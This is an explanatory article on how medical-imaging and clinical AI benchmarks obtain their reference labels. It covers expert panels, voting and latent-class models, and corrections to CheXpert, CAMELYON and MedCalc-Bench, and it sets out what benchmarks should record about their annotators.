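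The expert standards therefore hid much of the AI's advantage. Against pathology and CT, its accuracy was 10.7 points higher than the radiologists'. Against the expert standards, the lead was between 1.1 and 5.4 points. They also understated how much the program helped the radiologists. With it, their sensitivity rose by 6.4 points when scored against pathology, but by only 2.8 against the majority vote. (Two of the four researchers had received grants from Lunit, which gains from that finding, though the mechanism would be the same for any program that finds cancers the experts miss.)

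The latent-class labels were the most accurate standard but did not produce the most accurate scores. They gave the radiologists a sensitivity of 83.2%, while the single expert's labels gave 77.3%, which was closer to the true 66.4%. The expert's errors probably partly cancelled out. About three of the expert's positive labels were on healthy patients, and radiologists who correctly called these patients normal were marked as missing disease, which lowered their measured sensitivity.

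The study is too small to rank the rules firmly. With 50 cancers, a measured sensitivity of 72.6% could reflect a true value anywhere from about 59% to 83%, and the latent-class estimate beat the majority vote by only about two cancers. The latent-class estimate also used ten readers, while the vote used seven and the other standards used one to three. The healthy group had completely clear CT scans, so the study could not test specificity on scars or benign nodules. Huh and colleagues warn against applying the results directly to other tasks.

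### What a discussion can and cannot rescue

The two consensus panels had the lowest sensitivity in the Korean study, but Google had chosen discussion for an earlier project because it expected discussion to increase sensitivity. *Developing Deep Learning Models for Chest X-rays with Adjudicated Image Labels* (Steiner and Shetty, 2019) describes how three radiologists reviewed every test image for pneumothorax, nodules and masses, fractures, and airspace opacities. They settled disagreements in an online system that hid their names, so that seniority or force of personality would not decide the label. Google released the results for 4,374 images from ChestX-ray14, including 1,962 from the test set.

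Steiner and Shetty report that the panel's discussions often brought out difficult findings that only one of its three radiologists had noticed. A majority vote would have recorded these as absent. They show a pneumothorax at the top of the left lung that the panel and Google's AI found but radiologists reading alone missed. Four other radiologists read the test images individually. Judged against the panel's labels, they found about 79% of the pneumothoraces in ChestX-ray14 but only 52% in a second collection, from the Apollo Hospitals network. Steiner and Shetty attribute the lower figure to harder cases.

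Neither project shows whether discussion is better than voting. Google had no CT scans to check whether the findings its panel added were real. The Seoul researchers did know the truth, but each panel had different members, so the poor result could be due to weaker readers rather than the discussion. The panelists there also knew each other as colleagues, so one may have given way to another. A fair test would have the same readers vote first and then discuss, and would check both results against CT.

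### Eight radiologists on the CheXpert test set

Eight radiologists labelled CheXpert's 500 test studies for 14 findings, and the majority vote of five of them, chosen at random, served as the correct answer. Abdalla and Fine (2023), in *Hurdles to Artificial Intelligence Deployment*, examined how much depends on that choice by forming other panels from the same eight people. If the eight split five to three on a finding, 10 of the 56 possible panels of five give the minority's answer. If they split four to four, half the panels say yes and half say no.

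Experts disagree more often about some findings than others. *CheXpert chest radiograph test annotations* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and Ko, 2019) reports that radiologists agreed more than 90% of the time on pneumothorax and on support devices such as tubes and pacemakers, but had low agreement on pneumonia and consolidation. These raw percentages overstate agreement on a rare finding like pneumothorax, because radiologists who mostly mark it absent will often agree by chance. Still, a pacemaker is easy to see, whereas diagnosing pneumonia depends partly on judging why the lung looks white, and these radiologists had no patient histories to help them.

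Abdalla and Fine also compared the lists of findings in CheXpert, ChestX-ray14 and one commercial product, and found that less than 50% of the categories overlapped. Adding more readers cannot fix this mismatch, because even readers who agree perfectly on "infiltration" provide no label for testing a system that reports "consolidation".

Elangovan and colleagues used the same 500 studies to examine how scores change where the five radiologists disagreed. They compared the majority label with the answers of the three radiologists who had not voted and of several AI models, including Google's Gemini 3, which has since been superseded.

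| Finding | Studies split 3–2 | Accuracy on these: radiologists, Gemini 3 | Unanimous studies | Accuracy on these: radiologists, Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 142 | 66%, 63% | 162 | 98%, 91% |
| Lung opacity | 106 | 62%, 59% | 269 | 96%, 89% |
| Support devices | 50 | 67%, 62% | 345 | 98%, 72% |

Elangovan and colleagues argue that cases on which experts disagree barely separate experts from guessers. If 60% of radiologists would give the majority answer for an X-ray, another radiologist from the same population will match the label about 60% of the time, however skilled, and someone who tosses a coin will match it 50% of the time. On support devices, the radiologists led Gemini 3 by five points where the panel had split and by 26 where it was unanimous. Elangovan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting scores separately for each level of agreement.

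The advice is good, but some of the evidence is thin. That evidence includes Gemini 3's F1 score for an enlarged heart, which nearly matches the radiologists' overall (0.66 against 0.68) but is only half as high as theirs on the unanimous studies (0.35 against 0.70). Only six of the 162 unanimous studies showed an enlarged heart. The theory behind the advice defines the correct answer as whatever most experts say, but for a third of the cancers in Seoul, most experts were wrong.

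### Estimating ability and difficulty together

A majority vote treats every reader and every X-ray alike. The latent-class model in the five-reader example lets the readers differ, and GLAD (short for "generative model of labels, abilities and difficulties", from 2009) lets the cases differ too. For reader i and case j, it assumes that

chance of a correct label = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_i × β_j))

Here α (alpha) is the reader's ability and β (beta) is how clear the case is. A reader with α = 0 guesses, and one with a negative α is wrong more often than right. As β approaches 0, even the best reader's accuracy approaches 50%.

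Nobody knows α, β or the true labels at the start, so a computer estimates them in turns. It begins with a rough guess at the labels, such as the majority vote, and finds the abilities and clarities that best explain which experts agreed with that guess. It then uses these to recalculate the probability of each label, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

Under the formula, if "yes" and "no" are equally likely beforehand, the natural logarithm of the odds of "yes" is β times the summed abilities of the readers who said yes minus the summed abilities of those who said no, with the subtraction done first. Suppose the abilities are 1.0 for A, 3.0 for B, 0.8 each for C and D, and 0.9 for E. A and B total 4.0 against 2.5 for the others, a difference of 1.5.

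| | Clear X-ray (β = 1) | Hard X-ray (β = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that B is right | 95% | 71% |
| Chance that C is right | 69% | 56% |
| Probability of a pneumothorax when only A and B say yes | 82% | 61% |

So the same five answers justify less confidence on a hard X-ray. But GLAD gives each reader a single ability, so it cannot represent someone like A, who finds nearly every pneumothorax but also raises false alarms. Five answers are also very few for estimating how clear an X-ray is.

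A mistake shared by several experts does more damage. Suppose A, C, D and E all mistake a skin fold for a pneumothorax. Their abilities add up to 3.5 against B's 3.0, so on a clear X-ray the model gives a pneumothorax a probability of 62%. In the next round, the estimate of B's ability falls because B contradicted the probable label, and B's correct answers count for less on every other X-ray. If B makes the same mistake as the rest, the model rates the X-ray as easy and the wrong label as nearly certain.

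Experts sometimes make the same mistakes. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* examined close-up skin images that several neural networks consistently got wrong. Dermatologists' agreement with the recorded labels fell from a kappa of 0.61 on ordinary images to 0.08, close to chance, on the difficult ones. Their agreement with one another fell much less, from 0.46 to 0.28. The two comparisons use different versions of kappa, but the pattern suggests that the dermatologists sometimes made the same mistakes as one another on the images the networks got wrong.

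Weighting readers also requires knowing who gave which answer, and public datasets do not always record this. The release of SCIN, a collection of skin photographs that patients took themselves, combines three dermatologists' diagnoses in one list. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) had to reconstruct each dermatologist's part from the order of the confidence ratings.

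### Raw readings beside a separate gold standard

*CytoCrowd* (Si, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is a dataset built for comparing these methods. It contains 446 microscope images of cells with separate readings by four pathologists, each with more than ten years' experience. The pathologists drew a box around every cell or group of cells they thought important and assigned it to one of 34 categories. A fifth pathologist, with more than 15 years' experience, then reviewed all 14,579 boxes and reduced them to a gold standard of 6,402 objects.

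The four pathologists disagreed most about what was worth marking. Only 11% of the cells were marked by all four, and 35% were marked by just one. Si and colleagues tested six ways of merging the categories against the gold standard. Plain majority voting was right for 90.3% of the objects. Dawid and Skene's method, a latent-class model from 1979 that estimates which categories each reader tends to confuse, was right for 89.3%, and the other four scored between 85.5% and 89.6%.

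Si and colleagues conclude that weighting may offer no advantage when all the readers are reliable. That is plausible, and the number of categories probably matters too. With 34 categories, Dawid and Skene's method has to estimate how often each pathologist makes each of 1,122 possible confusions, using fewer than 4,000 boxes per pathologist. In Seoul there were only two categories and ten readers, which makes the estimation much easier.

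The comparison is also biased towards the majority vote. The senior pathologist worked from the four colleagues' boxes, and was likely to keep a category that three of them had chosen. The accuracy figures cover only objects that the merged boxes had located correctly, so they leave out disagreement over what to mark. Si and colleagues acknowledge that a gold standard from one person may carry that person's bias, and suggest adding labels confirmed by biopsy.

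### Scoring against the spread of opinion

All these rules produce a single label, but some researchers would rather keep the disagreement and score systems against it. In image analysis, this idea dates back to at least 1997, when a paper judged an algorithm good if it agreed with the experts as well as they agreed with each other. Daks, Lovchinsky and colleagues returned to the question in *Discrepancy Ratio* (2020), for medical images on which experts often disagree.

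Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, worked out the approach for skin photographs with 419 possible conditions. Several dermatologists had ranked the likely diagnoses for each case. The usual way to get a label from such rankings is to give a diagnosis 1 point for each first place, 1/2 for each second and 1/3 for each third, then keep the diagnosis with the highest total.

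Reducing several opinions to a single label can hide a serious diagnosis. In one of their cases, four of six dermatologists listed a haemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels, and five listed melanoma. If tied diagnoses all get the full points for their rank, the haemangioma scores 3.5 and the melanoma 3.3, so the label is "haemangioma" and omits the possible cancer. Two systems each named three candidates for this case. System A's list included the haemangioma but not the melanoma, and System B's included both. Both systems count as correct against the single label, even though System A missed the melanoma.

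Stutz and colleagues instead use a statistical model to draw many plausible versions of the combined ranking, in some of which the melanoma comes first. A system's credit for a case is the share of versions in which the leading diagnosis is on its list:

adjusted accuracy = average over all cases of P(leading diagnosis is on the system's list)

Under one of Stutz and colleagues' two models, System A gets a credit of 0.70 for this case and System B gets 1. Under the other, A gets 0.52 and B gets 0.99. The credit also depends on a setting for how much to trust the dermatologists, which the researchers cannot measure, so they report results over a range of values.

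At least a quarter of the cases had no stable leading diagnosis. Accuracy for the whole test set varied by up to four percentage points between the most and least favourable versions of the labels, and scoring against one fixed label usually gave figures that were too high. The ranking of the four systems changed when the researchers required a system's list to match the two or three leading diagnoses exactly. Two dermatologists reviewed the most uncertain cases and attributed most of the disagreement to missing information or unclear photographs, and little of it to mistakes.

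One objection is that the patient has only one diagnosis, and a biopsy could show whether a growth is a melanoma. A system that recognises a melanoma most dermatologists missed loses credit under this scoring, as Lunit's program did in Seoul. The spread of opinion also does not reveal mistakes that experts share. Eight of the 50 Korean cancers were invisible on the X-ray, and readers would mostly agree that such an X-ray is normal. Stutz and colleagues concede that their estimate may not reach the truth even with unlimited annotators.

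Better tests involve judgement too. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) notes that pathologists reach only moderate agreement on skin tissue, and *The problem with the 'truth'* makes a similar point about endometriosis, where surgeons' and pathologists' findings also vary with the person interpreting them. This weakens the case for letting a biopsy settle the label, but a biopsy still contains information that a photograph lacks, whoever reads it. The spread of opinion is most useful for cases without a biopsy, especially if the system's job is to decide who needs one. For that decision, it matters more that five dermatologists mentioned melanoma than which diagnosis scored highest.

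Elangovan and colleagues object that keeping the spread of expert labels does not make uncertain cases more useful for telling a strong system from a weak one. On an X-ray that five readers split three to two, a system that gives the majority answer would score 0.6 and one that gives the minority answer would score 0.4. The gap of 0.2 accurately reflects the uncertainty about that X-ray, but even many such cases provide little evidence of which system is better.

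### Specialty, seniority and the number of readers

The best evidence on panel size comes from Huh and colleagues in Seoul, who formed 502 panels of different sizes from their ten experts. Going from three readers to nine raised the sensitivity of the majority vote from 65.3% to 68.0%, and its specificity from 98.4% to 100%. Adding readers corrects individual slips, but it helps only on cases that most readers get right. If each reader independently has a 70% chance of spotting a cancer, a majority vote finds it 78% of the time with three readers and 90% with nine. If the chance is 40%, the vote finds it 35% of the time with three readers and only 27% with nine. For this reason, *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models* warns that majority votes can miss difficult but critical findings.

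Seniority is a weaker guide than the "most senior reader" rule implies. The most experienced Korean expert found slightly more cancers than the majority of seven but also raised false alarms, and was less accurate overall (82.1% against 84.3%), though one person's results are little evidence about experience in general. In *Inter- and Intra-Observer Agreement When Using a Diagnostic Labeling Scheme*, six radiologists with one to 16 years' experience labelled 100 chest X-rays twice. They agreed best on broad, descriptive labels, and the less experienced ones struggled with specific diagnoses. Experience may therefore matter little for a broad label such as "opacity" but a good deal for a specific diagnosis such as "pneumonia". Experienced readers also need clear definitions. *Prevention is better than cure* (2023) found remarkably low consistency between radiologists who all had at least eight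 years' experience, and attributed this to unclear annotation rules.

Specialty matters most when the label is a diagnosis. In a study of 652 physicians, reported in The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis*, an AI model beat the less experienced clinicians but not the expert dermatologists. If the less experienced clinicians had supplied the labels, many of the cases the model got right and they got wrong would have counted as model errors. For simpler questions, such as whether two skin photographs are duplicates, a specialist adds little over a layperson or crowd worker.

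Three thoracic radiologists who read independently and then discuss their disagreements would be a sensible panel for the hospital's 1,000 chest X-rays. Adding six more readers would triple the reading time, and in Seoul a vote of nine still missed 16 of the 50 cancers. The money for extra readers would probably be better spent searching the archive for later CT scans, including for X-rays the readers agreed on, because they won't disagree about a cancer that none of them can see.

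## Do scores and rankings change when a test set is corrected?

Correcting medical test sets has changed reported scores by anywhere from almost nothing to more than 20 points. AUROC mostly stayed the same on the six skin-image collections that Gröger and colleagues cleaned. Pathologists who reviewed a well-known set of breast cancer slides mostly removed images, and scores rose slightly. A Stanford team that audited a text benchmark mostly replaced answers, and leading models scored about 20 points higher.

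### The CAMELYON slides

Breast cancer often spreads first to the lymph nodes in the armpit. Surgeons remove the nodes most likely to be affected, and a pathologist searches thin slices of them for tumour cells. Litjens, Bandi and colleagues (2018), in *1399 H&E-stained sentinel lymph node sections of breast cancer patients*, published 1,399 scanned slides for developing AI systems that do this search. CAMELYON16, the older part, has 399 slides labelled as tumour or normal. CAMELYON17 has 1,000 slides, half for training and half for testing, with four labels based on the size of the tumour deposit: negative, isolated tumour cells (up to 0.2 mm, or fewer than 200 cells), micrometastasis (up to 2 mm) and macrometastasis.

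Ling, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Comprehensive Benchmark for Pathological Lymph Node Metastasis*, reviewed all 1,399 slides. File names in the CAMELYON16 training set contained "tumor" or "normal", so the team renamed the files before the pathologists saw them and later published a list matching the old and new names. A mid-level pathologist checked the labels and outlined the tumours, and a senior pathologist checked this work for consistency. This protects less against one person's mistakes than two independent readings would.

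The team removed 49 slides and kept 1,350.

| Reason for removal | Slides |
|---|---|
| Effects of cancer treatment, such as dead or scarred tissue | 26 |
| Blur in part of the slide | 12 |
| Poor quality | 4 |
| Suspicious regions that might or might not be cancer | 4 |
| Poor staining | 3 |

Few labels changed in the training half of CAMELYON17, where the changes can be checked. *Small-lesion evidence under budgeted whole-slide acquisition* (Ahmed and Namira, 2026) reports that the review moved three slides in that half from macrometastasis to micrometastasis. The class totals imply that the eight slides removed from that half were all labelled macrometastasis. The team also removed 28 slides from the test half, whose official labels have never been public. Ling and colleagues do not explain which labels they used for the "original" test half in their comparison.

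### Twelve methods, before and after

A scanned slide is too large for a neural network to process at once, so software cuts it into thousands of patches. A network called an encoder turns each patch into a list of numbers, and a combining method merges these lists into one answer for the slide. Ling and colleagues tested 12 combining methods with three encoders on CAMELYON17. They trained and tested each pairing three times on the original data and three times on the corrected data.

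AUROC rose in 29 of the 36 pairings, and the median change across all pairings was a gain of 0.7 points on a 0-to-100 scale. The F1 score, averaged over the four classes, rose in about half of the pairings and fell in the others. The table shows eight of the methods with one encoder, UNI.

| Method | AUROC, original | AUROC, corrected | F1, original | F1, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAM-MB | 95.0 | 95.9 | 77.4 | 74.5 |
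| FR-MIL | 94.3 | 96.0 | 75.0 | 78.3 |
| AMD-MIL | 94.0 | 94.8 | 70.2 | 73.6 |
| TransMIL | 93.7 | 95.2 | 69.0 | 70.4 |
| WiKG | 93.6 | 95.0 | 63.9 | 73.3 |
| DSMIL | 92.7 | 93.1 | 67.7 | 62.6 |
| DTFD | 92.7 | 94.5 | 66.6 | 61.0 |
| Max-MIL | 84.1 | 77.9 | 47.2 | 41.3 |

CLAM-MB still ranked first after the correction when Ling and colleagues combined both measures over all three encoders. By F1 alone, the top method changed for all three. FR-MIL overtook CLAM-MB with UNI, CLAM-MB overtook TransMIL with Gigapath, and AMD-MIL overtook WiKG with PLIP. In the UNI ranking of 12 methods, WiKG rose from ninth to fourth and DSMIL fell from fifth to ninth.

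Much of this reshuffling may be due to chance. According to the published totals, the corrected test half contains only ten slides with isolated tumour cells, yet that class makes up a quarter of the average F1 score. A method that recognises two more of those ten slides gains five points of average sensitivity. Results also vary between training runs. Max-MIL's AUROC with UNI had a standard deviation of 12 points over its three runs on the corrected data, compared with 1.4 before correction, so its large fall probably reflects a failed run.

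The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of cleaning the test set, because Ling and colleagues cleaned the training slides too. A method could score higher because it learned from better slides or because the test became easier. Scoring one trained system on both the original and cleaned versions of the test half would separate these effects.

*Comprehensive Benchmark Dataset for Pathological Lymph Node Metastasis in Breast Cancer Sections* (Ling, Lei and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the study, adds an experiment that comes close to testing this. Using nine encoders and three combining methods, the team put the removed slides back into either the training data or the test data of the merged collection. Scores mostly stayed about the same when the slides went back into the training data but dropped markedly when they went back into the test data. Cleaning the test data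 therefore probably accounts for most of the gain, although the paper shows the size of the drop only in a chart.

### An audit of MedCalc-Bench

*MedCalc-Bench* (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) is a text benchmark with 1,047 test questions based on 55 online calculators that doctors use. One calculator gives the LACE score, which estimates a patient's risk of soon returning to hospital. A patient who stayed four days (4 points) after an emergency admission (3), has diabetes and heart failure (2) and visited the emergency department twice in the past six months (2) scores 11. An answer counts as correct if it is within 5% of the label.

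To produce the labels, GPT-3.5 matched notes to calculators, GPT-4 extracted the values from the notes, and hand-written scripts did the arithmetic. An audit by Ye and colleagues, first posted in December 2025 and revised in April 2026, found errors at each step. One question asks for an anion gap corrected for albumin, a blood protein. The patient's sodium, chloride and bicarbonate give a gap of 136 − 101 − 5 = 30, and the correction adds 2.5 for each unit that albumin is below 4. The notes contain no albumin value. GPT-4 apparently used the haemoglobin value, 17.1, instead, and the script calculated 30 + 2.5 × (4 − 17.1) = −2.75. The benchmark would mark a system wrong for replying that the albumin was missing. Another script counted one part of the Glasgow Coma Scale twice, a mistake that can affect every question using that calculator.

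The audit had three stages:

- Five copies of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, checked each existing label and the values behind it. At least four of the five called the label wrong in 279 cases (26.6%).
- Five other copies calculated each answer from scratch without seeing the label, and could reply that the notes did not allow an answer. They reached sufficient agreement on 887 of the 1,047 questions. Their answer differed from the label by more than 5% in 220 cases, and in another 66 they found the question unanswerable. Together these make 286, or 27.3% of the test set.
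- Three physicians calculated the answers to 50 of those 286 disputed questions, one physician per question, without seeing either label. The recomputed labels matched the physicians' answers in 37 cases (74%) and the original labels in 10 (20%).

The 20% applies only to the disputed questions, not the whole benchmark, because the physicians saw no others. Ye and colleagues conclude that "at least" 27% of the test labels are likely wrong or impossible to compute, but their evidence is a little weaker than that. If the physicians' verdicts held for all 286 disputed labels, about 57 of the originals would be acceptable and about 229, or 22% of the test set, would be wrong. Errors among the 160 questions on which the copies of Gemini disagreed could easily raise the figure to 27% or more. No physician checked a sample of the 601 labels on which both methods agreed, so nobody knows how many mistakes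 the two methods share.

Ye and colleagues then ran four leading models of February 2026 on the 887 questions and scored the same answers against both sets of labels. The models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% against the original labels, and 16 to 23 points higher against the corrected ones. Only the labels changed, so this comparison doesn't have CAMELYON's problem of changed training data. The original scores and the gains each vary by about seven points across the models, so the correction could also change which model ranks first.

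The new scores may be somewhat too high. Most of the corrected labels come from a language model that searched the web and ran code, as the tested models did, so the tested models may share some of its mistakes. The physicians disagreed with the recomputed label in 13 of their 50 cases, so the labeling model does make mistakes.

### The same labels used for training

In a separate experiment, Ye and colleagues tested how the wrong labels affect a model trained on them. They trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on the same 4,593 questions by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model when its answer matches the label. They used the original labels to reward one copy and the recomputed labels to reward the other.

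Both copies of the model started at 28% on the 50 questions that physicians had answered. Late in training, the copy trained on recomputed labels averaged 51.9% and the copy trained on original labels averaged 38.4%. The 13.5-point difference is about seven questions. It overstates the effect on ordinary questions, because these were chosen for having labels that disagreed between the two sets. On the 887 test questions, the copy trained on recomputed labels led by 8.7 points, but the answer key for those questions came from the same process as its rewards. On three other medical question sets, it led by only about one point.

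Training on the removed CAMELYON slides did little harm, but training on MedCalc-Bench's original labels did considerable harm, likely because the errors are of different kinds. Most of the removed slides were treated or blurred, and their labels may well have been right. A faulty script repeats the same kind of wrong answer, and a model rewarded for matching those answers can learn the error.

### Does cleaning remove the hard cases?

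One objection to cleaning a benchmark is that it makes the test easier and less like hospital work. Many patients have chemotherapy before breast cancer surgery, and pathology laboratories have to examine their lymph nodes too, so a hospital would want to know if a system does badly on the 26 treated slides. Ling and colleagues justify removing them by saying that treatment effects may interfere with building models. That is a reason to leave such slides out of training, but not out of a test. They call the removed slides "noisy" and take the lower scores as a sign that noise makes a test unreliable, but the scores may equally have dropped because the systems are worse at reading treated tissue.

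The effect on accuracy is limited because the team removed only 28 of the 500 slides in the test half of CAMELYON17. If a system is right on 85% of the remaining 472 slides and wrong on all 28 removed ones, its accuracy on the full 500 is 80%, so the removal could add at most about five points. That is still larger than most differences between the methods in the table.

A laboratory can often rescan a blurred, poorly stained or poor-quality slide, or stain a fresh slice, so a system's score on the bad scan is a poor measure of how well it recognises cancer. A hospital still needs some way to notice the bad scan. For the four suspicious slides, the pathologists had no firm answer to score against.

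The reply is weaker for treated slides. Treatment can break a large deposit into scattered remnants, which makes labels based on size hard to apply, but a pathologist can usually still say whether cancer is present. It would have been better to keep these slides as a separate group with its own score. That score would be rough, since a system that was right on 18 of the 26 could have a true accuracy on treated slides anywhere from about half to more than four fifths. But it would show readers a weakness that removing the slides hides.

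Even if a benchmark keeps its hard slides, reporting only one average can hide poor results on them. Ahmed and Namira tested SASHA, a system that saves computing time by examining only selected regions of a slide closely. Compared with the system's own analysis of whole slides, the AUROC for all slides with tumour fell from 0.931 to 0.867. For slides with only isolated tumour cells, it fell from 0.753 to 0.563, not far above guessing. Larger deposits are more common in the data, so the average hid most of the drop on these slides.

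The MedCalc-Bench audit handled unanswerable questions better, keeping them in the test with "not available" as the correct answer. Doctors often work with incomplete notes, so the corrected test is closer to practice in that respect. However, the scores for leading models leave out the 160 questions on which the copies of Gemini could not agree, and these are probably among the hardest. The gap of 16 to 23 points is a fair comparison because both sets of labels cover the same 887 questions, but the scores would probably be lower on the full test set.

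### Living with two versions

Scores from before and after a correction are not comparable. If a benchmark's makers change only the labels, anyone who saved a system's answers can rescore them in minutes. If they also change the training data, as in CAMELYON, developers have to retrain every system, and some older systems will never get a new score.

Mixing versions can mislead even careful readers. In January 2026, Anthropic published MedCalc-Bench scores for its Claude models without naming the version of the benchmark. Ye and colleagues tried to reproduce two of them, for models that newer ones have since replaced:

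| Model | Anthropic's figure | Reproduction, version 1.0 | Reproduction, version 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.9% | 50.7% | 65.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54.4% | 62.6% | 80.5% |

They conclude that Anthropic probably used version 1.0. Someone who compared Anthropic's 54.4% with another company's score on version 1.2 could mistake a difference between test sets for a difference between models. Better labels don't explain all of the 15- and 18-point differences between versions, because the benchmark's makers had replaced about 70% of the test questions and labels.

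The dataset's makers posted versions 1.1 and 1.2 in November 2025 and a revision called "Verified" in December. Ye and colleagues welcome the updates but complain that the release notes are too brief to show how the labels changed, and that outsiders cannot audit a dataset that keeps changing. Other teams have made their own corrections. After a clinician review, one group recommended removing 10.3% of the original test questions. It also had a language model grade each calculation step, and under that stricter scoring GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 62.7% to 43.6%.

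A benchmark also needs a maintainer because correct labels can go out of date. For example, doctors convert doses of different opioids to a common scale. Older guidance from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention multiplied methadone doses above 60 mg a day by 12, while the current guidance multiplies them by 4.7. A dose of 80 mg a day converts to 960 under the old rule and 376 under the new one. Some US states still appear to follow the old schedule, so the maintainer needs to record which rule each label uses.

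Corrected datasets can still have faults. Ahmed and Namira took 174 slides with tumour from the corrected CAMELYON17 training half. Fifteen had no tumour outlines, and three had outlines that they considered doubtful. The correction also removed slides, which affects the official CAMELYON17 challenge, where each patient's cancer stage is predicted from five slides. Eight patients in the training half now have only four, and each missing slide showed a macrometastasis, so the remaining slides may indicate a lower stage.

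The original CAMELYON files are still available on Amazon's open data registry, as AWS's *CAncer MEtastases in LYmph nOdes challeNge (CAMELYON) Dataset*. The corrected release contains new labels, tumour outlines and precomputed features but no slide images, so anyone who wants the images has to download them from the old source and match them to the new labels. WILDS, a collection of datasets for testing how systems cope with data from new sources, includes small patches cut from the original CAMELYON17 slides, and *Divide and Conquer Self-Supervised Learning for High-Content Imaging* (2025) tests its systems on those patches.

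Some papers from 2025 and 2026 use the corrected version, and others use the original. Ahmed and Namira worked with the corrected labels in November 2026 and report that SASHA's developers had used them too. But in *Federated Distillation for Whole Slide Image via Gaussian-Mixture Feature Alignment* (May 2026), the class counts for the five hospitals add up to the original totals. *WSD-MIL* (2025) uses all 399 original CAMELYON16 slides but swaps the two classes in its description, listing 239 slides with tumour and 160 without. *Weakly Semi-supervised Whole Slide Image Classification by Two-level Cross Consistency Supervision* (2025) still counts 400 slides, although CAMELYON16's makers had dropped one as a duplicate.

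If a paper does not name the version of the dataset it used, the class counts can identify it. The original training half of CAMELYON17 has 59 micrometastases and 87 macrometastases, and the corrected one has 62 and 76.

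## What should a benchmark say about its annotators?

Class counts can show which version of CAMELYON17 a paper used, but finished labels can't show who made them or what the annotators saw. Only the benchmark's makers can record that, and they have to do it during labeling.

| What to record | Error that a reader can then detect |
|---|---|
| Number of readers per image | One person's slips and habits counting as the truth |
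| Specialty | Specific diagnoses from doctors who rarely make them |
| Certification | Trainees' labels passing as specialists' labels |
| Years of practice | Inexperienced readers missing subtle findings |
| Training on the task | Readers using different definitions, for example of a treated pneumothorax |
| Information shown | Labels that no system could reach from the image alone |
| Blinding | Labels that echo an old report, an AI's suggestion or a colleague |
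| Each reader's own labels | One careless reader, or a vote that was nearly tied |
| Agreement, for each finding | Labels for some findings that are little better than guesses |
| Rule for settling disputes | A senior reader's opinion presented as a consensus |
| Items changed or removed | A score that rose because the hard cases went |

Each reader's individual labels are the most useful information a benchmark can publish about its annotators. Anyone who has them can recalculate the agreement, replace a majority vote with another rule, or score a system separately on the disputed images, none of which is possible with only a published kappa.

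Annotators' credentials are easy to state, but they don't describe the labelling itself. Experience improves labels, though *Impact of Radiologist Experience on AI Annotation Quality in Chest Radiographs* found that it mattered mostly for complex structures. Some benchmarks therefore test their readers. In the competition described in *MIDRC mRALE Mastermind Grand Challenge*, which involved scoring the severity of COVID-19 from chest X-rays, 22 volunteer radiologists watched a training video and scored ten practice cases, and the organisers compared their scores with ones set earlier. *International Multicenter Validation of an Expanded AI Diagnostic System for 18 Pathologies* reports which readers labelled which images. Its ten readers included radiographers with more than ten years' experience, who labelled only bone and joint findings, while board-certified radiologists read all the chest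 images.

### "Labelled by experts" and a full account

Suppose the hospital with 1,000 chest X-rays publishes them with this description:

> Experts labelled the X-rays for pneumothorax.

It could instead have written:

> Three board-certified thoracic radiologists, with 8, 12 and 21 years in practice, read every X-ray independently. Each had first labelled 40 practice cases and got at least 36 right. They saw the X-ray and the patient's age and symptoms, but not the original report, the old label, any AI output or each other's answers. Pairs of readers agreed on 92% of the X-rays on average (kappa 0.69). All three agreed on 880 X-rays. They settled 95 of the other 120 by discussion and left 25 as uncertain. For the 150 patients who had a CT scan within a day, the hospital compared the panel's label with the CT and changed nine labels. The hospital had removed seven duplicates and five knee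 X-rays before the readings began. A separate file lists every reader's answers.

A company then reports that its system scored 94% on this test set, against 91% for a rival, and found 90% of the pneumothoraces.

| Claim about the system | With the short description | With the full account |
|---|---|---|
| It is right on 94% of the X-rays | It matched somebody's labels on 94% | It matched three thoracic radiologists on 94%, and readers can estimate how often they were wrong |
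| It finds 90% of pneumothoraces | Unsupported, because the experts may have missed many | Can be checked on the patients with a CT; elsewhere, it finds 90% of those the panel reported |
| It is better than its rival | Unsupported, because it may share the labels' mistakes | Can be checked on the 880 unanimous X-rays and the 150 with a CT |
| It is better than radiologists | Unsupported, because the same radiologists may have made the labels | Can be checked if other radiologists read the X-rays with a CT |
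| It copes with difficult cases | Unsupported | Can be checked on the X-rays that split the panel |

The full account lets readers do calculations that the short description did not, but it does not support every claim. Nine wrong labels in 150 is 6%, with a margin of error from 3% to 11%. If the panel was wrong equally often on the 850 patients without a CT, about 51 labels there are still wrong, or 5% of the test set. Wrong labels alone could then produce a lead of up to 10 points, so the company's 3-point lead proves little. There are too few CT patients to settle the matter, since 3 points among them is four or five X-rays. Doctors were also worried about these patients, so the 6% may not hold for the rest.

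### What guidelines and regulators ask for

Five of the 44 items in the 2024 version of CLAIM, a checklist for medical imaging papers, concern the reference standard. Tejani and colleagues ask researchers to define how they produced it (item 14), including the guidelines given to annotators and an atlas of examples for subjective grades, and to justify their choice (item 15), including the errors it is likely to contain. Item 16 says to "Specify the number of human annotators and their qualifications", such as expertise and subspecialty training, and also asks for the annotators' instructions and training materials. Item 17 asks for enough detail about the test set that another investigator could repeat the annotation, and item 18 asks for the methods used to measure variability between readers and resolve discrepancies.

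Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, set out a similar minimum for studies of diagnostic accuracy. Item 12 of *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* covers "Who undertook the annotations for the dataset (including experience levels and background)", and whether they did so during patient care or afterwards. Item 17b, on blinding, covers whether the people who set the reference standard had access to clinical information and to the AI's results. Researchers fill in the checklist with the page or paragraph where each point appears, so a completed form doesn't show whether the account is good enough.

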